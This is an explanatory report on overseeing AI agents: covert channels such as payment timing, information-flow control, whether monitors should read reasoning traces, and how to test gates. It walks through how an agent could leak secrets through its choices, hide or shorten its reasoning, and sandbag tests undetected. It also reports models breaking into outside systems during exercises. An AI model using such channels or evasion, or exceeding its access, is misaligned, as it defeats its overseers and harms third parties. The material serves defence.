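A gate can correctly approve an action without detecting the information it reveals. Suppose the invoice agent has read a list of planned redundancies and pays a supplier on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Someone outside the company knows that a Tuesday payment means more than a hundred redundancies. The payment gate approves the payment because the payee, amount and invoice are all in order.

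The side channel here is the timing of the payment. A side channel that somebody uses on purpose is a covert channel.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a wrong calculation, because a wrong calculation leaves wrong answers as evidence and a leak usually leaves no sign.

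Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds, and each has an equivalent for the invoice agent:

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | A note in a folder that outsiders can open |
| Legitimate | The bill for the program's services | The reference text on a payment |
| Covert | The program's effect on the speed of a shared computer | The time at which it makes a payment |

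A storage channel can be hard to recognise. In one of Lampson's examples, a program signals by opening or closing a file, without writing anything in it. A legitimate channel, such as the bill for using a program, is easy to find but hard to close. Even a bill in a strict format can carry a few bits or tens of bits. Noise from other users' activity slows a leak through a covert channel but doesn't stop it. A suitable code can get the information through as long as the program has some effect on the computer, however small.

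Total isolation would stop all three kinds, but Lampson considered it impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed "masking" instead, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the owner could refuse the job. The operating system would make the program's use of the computer match the customer's specification, slowing the program if necessary. A customer who found this too burdensome could accept some leakage and limit how much each channel carries.

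A confined program must also keep no memory between jobs. Otherwise it could save one customer's data and pass it to its owner the next time the owner ran it. Agents with persistent memory do not meet this requirement.

### Accidents and signals

Information can leak through a side channel without anyone intending it. A personal assistant that opens the websites of three cancer clinics reveals something about its user's health, even if it writes nothing on the subject. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which agents disclosed personal facts through clicks, scrolling and navigation.

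Deliberate signalling needs a receiver who can observe the agent's choices and knows the code. An attacker who plants hidden instructions can supply the code and be the receiver. A misaligned agent would need a partner, perhaps another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites work on secret collusion between agents, which found that detecting it can require combining signals from several agents.

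Accidental and deliberate leaks need different defences. An accidental leak stops when somebody changes the behaviour that causes it, for instance by giving the assistant a stored directory of clinics to search. A deliberate sender can switch to another channel when one closes, so the overseer has to consider every choice the agent still has.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, let an attacker extract a company's internal data without any intent on Copilot's part. Copilot read emails from outsiders alongside that data. Hidden instructions in an email could lead it to put some of the data into a web link, and the data left when software loaded the link automatically. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Automatic loading is easy to miss when listing the ways data can leave, because neither the user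 nor the agent seems to be sending anything.

### How much a free choice can carry

Suppose the invoice agent may pay each invoice in any of 16 time slots, all equally acceptable to the company. A choice among N equally acceptable actions can carry up to

log₂ N bits

so each payment can carry 4 bits. After 64 payments the agent could have sent 256 bits, enough for a complete encryption key. Every payment would be genuine, on time and to an approved supplier.

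A gate that checks content can't stop this, because no payment contains anything forbidden. The agent conveys the information by choosing among acceptable actions. It can do the same with wording. An email with 20 places where either of two phrases would do can carry 20 bits, so 13 such emails could carry the key. A better classifier wouldn't help, because none of the emails contains anything that would justify blocking it.

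The capacity falls more slowly than the number of options. Cutting the 16 slots to four only halves it, from 4 bits per payment to 2, so sending the key takes 128 payments instead of 64. The capacity reaches zero only when one slot is left.

The receiver may not need the whole key either. If the company stopped the agent after 50 payments, the agent would already have leaked 200 bits. The remaining 56 bits allow about 72 quadrillion possibilities, which specialised hardware can search.

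These figures are upper limits, because a supplier sees only its own payments and bank delays may obscure which slot a payment was sent in. The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm, since one bit is enough to reveal whether a company is about to be sold.

Masking closes the timing channel completely. If the agent only submits invoices and the payment system always pays at 10 a.m. on the due date, the agent no longer chooses when the system pays. It may still choose which invoices to query and how to word each query, so someone has to look for the remaining choices that could carry information.

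### Why one run proves nothing

The formal requirement that nothing leaks is called noninterference. It means that what outsiders can observe doesn't depend on the secret. Let p be the agent's ordinary inputs, s the secret and Out(p, s) everything outsiders can observe. For every p and every pair of possible secrets s₁ and s₂,

Out(p, s₁) = Out(p, s₂)

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so for agents the condition applies to the probability of each output.

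Schneider's monitors, which stop a run at its first forbidden step, can't enforce noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that whether a run is acceptable under noninterference depends on which other runs the system could produce. They therefore classify noninterference as a hyperproperty, meaning a property of sets of runs. Finkbeiner (2025) likewise writes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that information-flow requirements can't be judged from individual runs.

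Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the first system couldn't do, yet it reveals the secret every time. If the secret is 1 and the log contains a 1, either system could have produced it.

A gate on an agent can keep the list of permitted actions from depending on a secret, but the agent still picks from the list, and its choice can leak information about that secret.

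To test for leaks, an overseer could run the agent twice on the same task with different invented secrets. If a deterministic program gave different outputs, that would prove a leak. A language model's outputs vary anyway, so the overseer would need to compare many runs statistically. Even then, matching results wouldn't rule out an agent that signals only for certain secrets or on certain dates, so strong assurance has to come from how the system is built.

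### What practice settled for

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* says that some slow channels are part of a system's basic design and would cost too much to remove. It describes bandwidth above 100 bits per second as "high" because that was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and bandwidth below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends being able to audit the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

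These limits suit long documents better than short secrets. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes. The invoice agent's 64 payments, spread over a day, average about 0.003 bits per second, far below even the rate that calls for auditing. For an agent, counting the bits that could leak while the secret is still valid is more useful than measuring the rate.

Covert channels are also hard to repair. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. There may be no bug to fix, so closing the channel means changing what the software does for everyone. Four measures are common, and each has a drawback.

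Isolation gives the agent its own machine and storage, so no outsider can observe its files or its effect on a shared computer. It also includes blocking network routes. The company pays for hardware that sits idle part of the time, and the agent loses outside services it might have used.

A fixed format prevents an agent from choosing its own wording, which limits how much information it can send. An agent that can report only "paid", "held" or "queried" can send at most 1.6 bits per report, but it can't explain an unusual invoice. A short answer can still matter a great deal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft has approval for release. That one bit decides whether the whole document leaves, so the gate has to check that the source has the authority to give that answer.

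A one-way link lets data into the protected side and nothing back out. This suits an agent that analyses incoming reports for people in the same building, but not one that has to pay suppliers. Even in the first case, the sender of a report gets no confirmation that it arrived.

Rate limits and scheduled release slow leaks, but they also slow legitimate work. If an agent can send a message at any second of an hour, its choice of second can carry almost 12 bits. Releasing all messages on the hour removes those bits but delays the average message by half an hour. The agent can still pass information by choosing which hour to send in, or whether to send a message at all.

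A cap on the number of messages works better when the secret also expires. Suppose an agent can make ten choices a day that carry 4 bits each. Sending a 256-bit key would take it seven days. If the company replaces the key every night, at most 40 bits of any one key can leave this way, and guessing the other 216 is infeasible. This works only for passwords, keys and similar secrets, because the company can't replace a diagnosis or a planned corporate takeover every night.

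### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it through every later step, rather than trying to recognise secrets in the agent's output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read the data. When an agent combines two sources, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If finance and personnel may read the salary file, and finance and purchasing may read the supplier file, then only finance may read a report based on both.

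Let S be the set of permitted readers and R the set of people a message would reach. The gate allows the message only if

R ⊆ S

The label stays on the data when the agent paraphrases, translates or summarises it. An email based on the salary file can't go to a supplier, however innocent its wording. Labels therefore block information hidden in the wording, which a content check can miss.

The difficulty is that labels accumulate. Once an agent has read one confidential file, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that file, and soon it can send almost nothing. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, reduces this problem by dividing the work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

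1. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program for the task, without reading any untrusted documents.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and returns particular values, such as a client's name.
3. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the policy before every tool call.

Instructions hidden in a document can change a value, but they can't add a step to the program. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole program before any tool runs, so it catches a missing approval step before the agent has done hours of work. But it may reject some safe programs, because it also checks paths through a loop that can't actually happen.

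Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a similar system called Fides. They tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Without protection, 152 prompt injections succeeded. With Fides enforcing its policies, none did. The share of ordinary tasks completed, with no attack under way, fell in every type of work:

| Type of work | Unprotected agent | Fides with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% |
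| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss comes from the model handling the system badly. OpenAI's o1 did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks. The policy also causes some of the loss by design, because several banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and a system that treats files as untrusted has to refuse.

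Fides doesn't provide noninterference, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive because it would effectively forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Fides stops the agent from copying secret data into a message, but the agent can still reveal something about that data through its choice of actions. Its model also excludes timing and the length of network messages. The invoice agent could still leak information through its 16 time slots.

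In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. The guarantee deliberately doesn't cover whether a program finishes, which can reveal about one bit per run. One bit is rarely serious, but an agent that can restart the program freely can accumulate many. They found a weakness of this kind in a part of CaMeL that its labels didn't cover. Their proof also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, whereas a real agent calls outside services.

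The stronger guarantee didn't make their agent less useful than CaMeL in their tests. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each run three times with GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75%. CaMeL completed 67% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points either way. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both involved a task in which the user told the agent to make whatever payment was specified in a file, and the attacker had rewritten the file.

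Their agent keeps more of its usefulness partly because its program can declare a particular piece of outside data trusted before it reads anything untrusted. Without that option, task completion with another model fell from 75% to 62.5%, and the attack through the rewritten file failed. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which applies labels through an existing programming language, shows the same trade-off. Garby and colleagues report that the system completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them, and that its developers consider many of the lost tasks impossible under any secure policy.

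Labels also have to stay attached to data when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. Untrusted data from the first agent reached the third as part of its instructions, and the third agent obeyed a command hidden in the data. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0% when the labels were also passed between agents.

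In a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting the agents individually reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Carrying the labels between agents reduced it by only another 3.2 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from adopting information-flow control at all, and that loss seems to shrink as models improve.

People may try to get private information from a personal assistant by asking for it in clever ways. Shim and colleagues found that instructions to protect privacy often failed because the model had to recognise each request as a privacy matter. Their system, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and runs a check outside the model's conversation on every write and share. It reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5% against one new attack and kept them at or below 3.3% in all tests, which counted direct quotations, paraphrases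 and revealing edits as leaks. With FlowSeal, the assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival defence. FlowSeal still relies on a model to judge whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, though that model doesn't read the attacker's conversation.

None of these benchmarks measures deliberate signalling through choices such as timing. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo means that the attacks it tests failed, but the agent may still be able to send 4 bits of information through each payment.

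### Withholding the secret

The surest way to stop a leak is to keep the secret from the agent, because a gate can only narrow the channel. If the agent never receives the redundancy list, and can't fetch it or infer it from other data, its choices can't depend on it. Noninterference then holds, and nobody needs to study the timing of payments.

Many tasks need less secret data than agents usually get. The invoice agent can pay a bill without knowing the bank password if the gate holds the password. Fides lets an agent tell a tool to send a file without reading it. An agent that prepares a budget may need the total payroll, which ordinary code can calculate, but not 500 individual salaries. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two systems built on this idea. AirGapAgent limits the private data available to a conversation, and IsolateGPT keeps the data of different applications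 apart.

Withholding data has a drawback too, because an agent can't notice an error in figures it hasn't read. If one employee appears twice in the payroll, an agent that sees only the total will include the mistake in the budget. A separate session could check the individual salaries and report its findings to someone in personnel who is already allowed to see them. That session would have no other way to send information out and would keep no memory afterwards.

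Some agents have to know the secret, such as one that drafts the redundancy letters. That agent shouldn't also pay suppliers. The company can give it only that drafting task, have a person send the letters on a date fixed in advance, and delete the agent's working files when it finishes.

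## Whether the reasoning must be read as well

If the invoice agent timed its payments to signal coming layoffs, no check on the payments would reveal it, but the agent's reasoning trace might contain the plan. An overseer therefore has to decide whether to judge an agent by its actions alone, read its reasoning trace as well, or examine the model's internal activity too.

The argument for monitoring only actions is that the reasoning trace is just more text from the agent. It can be wrong or missing, and it doesn't change what the action does. A persuasive trace can also lead a judge to approve something harmful, such as a file deletion that the agent describes as "routine cleanup".

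The argument for reading the trace is that many actions are ambiguous. Suppose an agent compares two suppliers and recommends the more expensive one. It may have good reasons, or it may have followed a hidden instruction in that supplier's brochure, and the recommendation could read the same either way. A trace can also reveal a plan before it has any effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in May in which an agent that needed a missing file wrote in its reasoning that it could communicate by uploading a note. Saving a file on the shared package server might have looked like ordinary use, but the trace showed that the agent wanted to contact others.

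Some researchers also want to look inside the model, because the trace may not reflect what drives the action. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) accepts that traces are not guaranteed to match a model's internal computation, but finds that they often correlate with the high-level reasoning of current frontier models. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study OpenAI published in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that a trace can be incomplete as long as it lets a monitor predict something the overseer cares about, such as whether the agent will cause harm.

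### Why auto mode hides the agent's text

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic hides the agent's text from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. Anthropic also removes tool outputs, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the company's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't see the file, but it can still block the action because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

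The classifier needs the user's messages, since without them it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. But when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the set of real overeager actions.

Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. A better classifier might cope with the extra text but could still be misled by a convincing argument. The published comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether the agent's messages or the tool outputs caused the drop, because Anthropic reports adding them together, and it doesn't say how large the drop was.

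When the agent's text is hidden, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or invented it. Delegation can still expose the classifier to the agent's text, because the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the sub-agent's transcript, so a task nobody requested looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the agent delegates it, while the original request is still available for comparison.

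Anthropic still regards trace monitoring as a complement to action checks, but it doesn't follow that one judge should receive both kinds of evidence.

### Measuring what the trace adds

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already used another language model to monitor OpenAI's o3-mini for cheating on programming tasks. They found that monitoring could be far more effective when the monitor read o3-mini's reasoning trace than when it checked only actions and outputs.

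Guan and colleagues tested this more broadly. Their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, received the reasoning trace alone, the actions alone, or both. "Actions" here included the results of tool calls and the final answer, so this monitor had information that auto mode's classifier doesn't get. They scored each monitor by

(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that misses 20% of misbehaviour and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates.

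Monitors given only the reasoning trace did clearly better than those given only the actions, however much the agent was allowed to reason. Monitors given both generally did best. Longer traces were also easier to monitor, so an overseer could use a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can match a larger model that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it costs more to run.

How much this matters for a gate depends on what the monitors had to detect. In one group of tests, the researchers changed the prompt and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. For example, they added a patient's own guess to a set of symptoms and asked the model for a diagnosis. In another group, the monitor had to find evidence that the model had used a particular theorem to solve a problem. A one-line diagnosis or a number contains little evidence of how the model reached it,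 so monitors that can read the reasoning trace have an advantage in these tests.

Researchers can't be sure why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time on its own and 85% of the time after a hint that the answer is D. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore require a good monitor to flag at least that share of them.

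A third group of tests is closer to a gate's job, because the misbehaviour is in the model's actions. In some of them, the programming task was impossible, so any program that passed the checks must have cheated. In one trace, the model considered altering the program's clock and called this "arguably cheating". Traces helped less when an agent's tools failed and the agent claimed to have finished anyway. A simple lie probably takes no written reasoning, and the researchers found real misses in these cases.

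The overall scores combine all these tests, so they don't show how much a trace would add to a check on payments. For example, a trace showing which theorem the agent used wouldn't help a gate that compares account numbers.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of model, one that runs the same internal layers several times. Action-only monitors did much worse than monitors that read the trace. In several examples, more loops led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the clue the model had relied on, although the trace still did. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

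### When the evidence is in the action

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of deliberate sabotage in which the model received an ordinary programming task together with a secret harmful one, such as disabling a monitoring system. Monitors that received the model's actions did significantly better than a monitor that read only its reasoning trace. Almost no sabotage got past a monitor that had both and was set to flag anything doubtful.

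This doesn't contradict Guan and colleagues. An agent can't disable a monitoring system without a tool call, so the evidence has to be in the action, but a hint's influence on a diagnosis may appear only in the reasoning trace.

OpenAI had instructed Astra to do the sabotage, so the test measured what the model can hide, not what it tends to do. But even without instructions to hide anything, the model wrote much less reasoning during a forbidden action when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. The trace monitor then caught fewer cases, while the monitor with the full record caught them all.

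The full record doesn't always help. OpenAI also asked Astra to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, the trace monitor caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A part of OpenAI's production monitoring that received the full record caught almost none, with or without that instruction. A deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model doing this covertly. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, suggests looking instead for inconsistent results, such as failure on questions the model should be able to answer.

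### Why traces may become less useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls trace monitoring a "fragile" opportunity in its subtitle. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives one reason. Penalising a model in training for "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and the model learned to hide its intent. Developers who want traces to reveal a model's intent therefore have to tolerate some alarming reasoning in them.

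Models are also gaining control over how they write their reasoning. OpenAI once published a reassuring finding titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But according to figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, on traces of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.6 Sol could follow an instruction about how to write its reasoning 16.1% of the time, and Astra could do so 60.9% of the time.

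Astra also needs less written reasoning. In tests reported in its system card, AISI measured how difficult a maths problem each model could solve half the time without writing anything down. The difficulty, in minutes, was 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 for Astra, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. An agent that can do more without writing leaves less for an overseer to read.

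Monitoring the trace still works for plans that need long written reasoning. When OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly during programming work, a monitor looking for unrelated maths in the full record detected it every time. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a trace can help with a plan without revealing it, just as somebody plotting a revolution could keep train times in a notebook that the secret police read. The objection seems right, since the maths test covers only plans whose reasoning is itself suspicious. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

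Some overseers can't read the trace. Guan and colleagues left several Google and Anthropic models out of their comparison because those companies provided only summaries of the reasoning. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A company that buys access to a model should check how much of the reasoning it will receive before making traces part of its oversight.

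### A model that wrote that the internet was simulated

Anthropic has investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

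Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic took this as a sign that the model believed it was attacking simulated targets. Anthropic has since said that it shouldn't have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on its statements.

In the later investigation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet only 1% of the time after taking an action. Something in the long run of earlier work had biased how it read the evidence.

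Anthropic then replayed the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route. What the model wrote about its surroundings therefore did not reliably predict what it would do. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest, but a false account can mislead a monitor even if the model isn't lying.

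Anthropic ran the incident through a monitor that reviews agents' work after the event and reads their traces. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the trace's talk of a simulation misled it into classifying the activity as permitted. With the trace removed, the same monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions. Since only the text changed, this is unusually direct evidence against letting a judge read the agent's account.

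Another incident points the other way. An internal research model attacked systems belonging to outsiders, later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. The monitor would have flagged this incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't read the trace, would have blocked few of that model's actions:

| Incident | Monitor that reads the trace | Auto mode, without the trace |
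|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions flagged | 66% of actions blocked |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | 55% of actions blocked |
| Internal research model | Incident flagged after the model wrote about the harm | 7% of actions blocked |

Anthropic thinks auto mode did badly in the last case because the attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions told it to allow. The percentages don't measure the value of the trace in general, because they come from three replayed incidents and the two systems differ in other ways. Still, the systems had trouble with different incidents, and together they would probably have caught all three.

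### Keeping the two judges separate

The incidents suggest using two judges. One checks the actions without the trace, the other reads the trace, and either can stop the agent. The trace can then add a reason for suspicion but can't remove one. This makes sense because a written plan to break the rules is strong evidence against the agent, while an agent can easily write that everything is fine.

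Suppose the action judge has the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode, missing 17% of dangerous actions and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose also that a trace judge misses 30% and has the same false-alarm rate. A dangerous action now gets through only if both miss it:

- if their misses are independent: 0.17 × 0.30 = 5.1%
- if the trace judge catches nothing that the action judge misses: 17%

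The second judge can't raise the miss rate, whereas adding the trace to a single judge's input can, as it did with Mythos 5. But the second judge does raise the false alarm rate, to as much as 0.8% of harmless actions. The company with 10,000 actions a day would get up to 80 false alarms instead of 40.

Two separate judges can miss a case that looks suspicious only when someone compares the trace with the action. For example, an agent might write that it is backing up a database and then delete the database. This may partly explain why monitors with both inputs did best in Guan and colleagues' tests. An overseer with enough resources could give the second judge the full record, as long as the first judge never receives the trace.

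### What OpenAI changed after its incident

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by reading more traces. Its trace monitors had not been running on the evaluations in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In some traces, the agents openly described what they were doing. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope".

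OpenAI now requires trace monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The incident doesn't show that somebody had to read the traces, however. OpenAI also replayed parts of it through auto-review, a system that checks tool calls requiring extra permissions before they run. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Either check might have exposed the attack, but neither was running. The new monitors examine tool actions as well as traces, so their success in the replay can't be credited to the traces alone. OpenAI also improved its monitoring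 with knowledge of these events, so the replay results may be better than a first encounter would have produced.

An alert also has to lead to action. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual network activity, and staff traced it to agents in an evaluation that were using the package server as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. Küsters makes a related objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect misbehaviour in one agent's record isn't the same as having working alerts across millions of them. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 1,000 false alerts a day, and few teams could investigate each one within 30 minutes.

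Thirty minutes is also too long for some actions. An instant payment is final within seconds, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. A monitor that reads traces can prevent such harm only if it finishes before the tool call runs. It then becomes part of the gate and delays every action it checks.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity could in principle reveal something that neither the trace nor the action does. Anthropic later tried two tools on the Mythos 5 incident. One, a natural language autoencoder, briefly describes the activity in ordinary language. The other measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word.

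Anthropic looked at 234 actions for which the model's text explicitly referred to a simulated environment. For 44 of them (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The second tool found activity associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it didn't write down.

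Anthropic calls this evidence weak, partly because the first tool's output can include made-up details. Its descriptions can also be hard to interpret. Some described the model as "building a justification for continuing" when it answered questions about possible harm. That phrase might reveal a hidden motive, or it might just describe the answer, which was a justification.

A gate could in theory read internal activity before each tool call and hold the action if the activity contradicted the trace. These results fall far short of this. A gate that relied on the first tool's signal would have held about a fifth of those 234 actions, and nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate without knowing how often the same signal appears when the environment really is simulated. OpenAI lists monitoring of internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating as traces become less reliable. Such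 monitoring requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model from its developer don't have.

### Which actions need more than a gate

Whether the reasoning trace is worth reading depends on what could make the action harmful. If the harm would be visible in the action itself, a gate can check for it there. If the harm depends on why the agent chose the action, the trace may help. Some actions can't be judged without evidence beyond the action and the trace.

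| Kind of action | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an approved supplier, under a cap | Gate | The payee and amount are exact, and the cap limits the loss |
| Editing a document that has earlier versions | Gate, with later review | Somebody can compare the versions and restore the old one |
| Moving a machine within measured limits | Gate | Sensors can establish whether the movement is safe |
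| Summarising research | Review of the sources, plus the trace | A missing study looks the same whether the agent overlooked it or left it out on purpose |
| Advising which supplier to choose | Review of the advice, plus the trace | The trace may show that something other than price or quality influenced the choice |
| Writing code | Tests and review, plus the trace | The trace may show that the agent aimed to pass the tests without fixing the fault |
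| Taking a test of its own abilities | Neither is enough; compare results across related tasks | A deliberate error can look honest and need no written reasoning |
| Choosing among equally acceptable times or wordings | Neither is enough; withhold the secret | Every choice passes the gate, and the trace may not mention the code |
| Acting irreversibly in surroundings it may have misjudged | Neither is enough; check the surroundings independently | The trace may repeat the mistake, and the action may be right for the surroundings the agent describes |

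For the last row, the overseer needs facts that don't come from the agent. In the Mythos 5 incident, a connection to the real PyPI was enough to show that the exercise had reached the internet, so a network gate wouldn't have needed information about what the model believed.

A company that receives no traces can still use agents for the work in the middle rows, but a person then has to check the work itself. For a supplier recommendation, that person could compare the two quotes before reading the agent's advice.

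## Testing the gate and judging whether it is enough

An overseer who relies on a gate needs evidence that it works on the organisation's own systems. Testing should start with coverage, because a low miss rate means little if many actions never reach the gate. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes the same order for independent evaluators who work inside an AI developer. They would check that monitors cover every internal use of agents before testing whether the monitors detect misbehaviour.

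Claude Code shows how much coverage can matter. Shortly before auto mode became the default, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Suppose a company has no gate on a quarter of its sessions, and the gate on the rest misses 11% of dangerous actions. If dangerous actions are equally common in both groups, the share that gets through is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11 ≈ 33%

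Halving the classifier's miss rate would reduce this only to 29%. Putting the same classifier on every session would reduce it to 11%.

### Coverage

In a coverage test, a tester tries to produce each effect listed in the inventory without going through the gate. For the invoice agent, the tester could use the agent's account and tools to send $1 to an account that the company owns but hasn't approved as a payee. The tester would try the shell, the browser, a sub-agent and a scheduled job as well as the payment tool, and every attempt should fail.

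A tester can try only the routes somebody has thought of. Comparing the gate's log with the actual effects can reveal others. If the bank statement lists 1,240 payments in a month and the gate approved 1,237, somebody has to explain the other three. A colleague may have made them by hand, or the agent may have a route that isn't in the inventory.

This comparison can't find a route that nobody used that month. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, therefore argues that an evaluation should count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that occurred. Let E be the effects that the controls allow, P the effects that the policy permits and O the effects observed in testing. The two things to count are

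observed violations: O \ P
possible violations: E \ P

where "\" means "except those in". Every observed effect is also a possible one, so a test with no observed violations can still leave many possible ones.

Suppose the agent's bank login can pay any account, up to the company's balance, but in 1,000 test runs the agent pays only approved suppliers. The test finds no violations, yet a single hidden instruction might be enough to make the agent pay an unapproved account. The assessor has to examine what the login permits to find this problem, because the agent's behaviour gives no sign of it.

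The survey also proposes test environments that create conditions that are rare in ordinary runs, such as a timeout, a withdrawn approval or two simultaneous requests. The results should report separately the requests that the gate blocked, the violations it let through and the permitted plans it wrongly rejected. Otherwise testers might credit the gate with stopping an attack that the agent never attempted. The survey doesn't build such a benchmark, so an organisation would have to write these tests itself.

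### Planted dangerous actions

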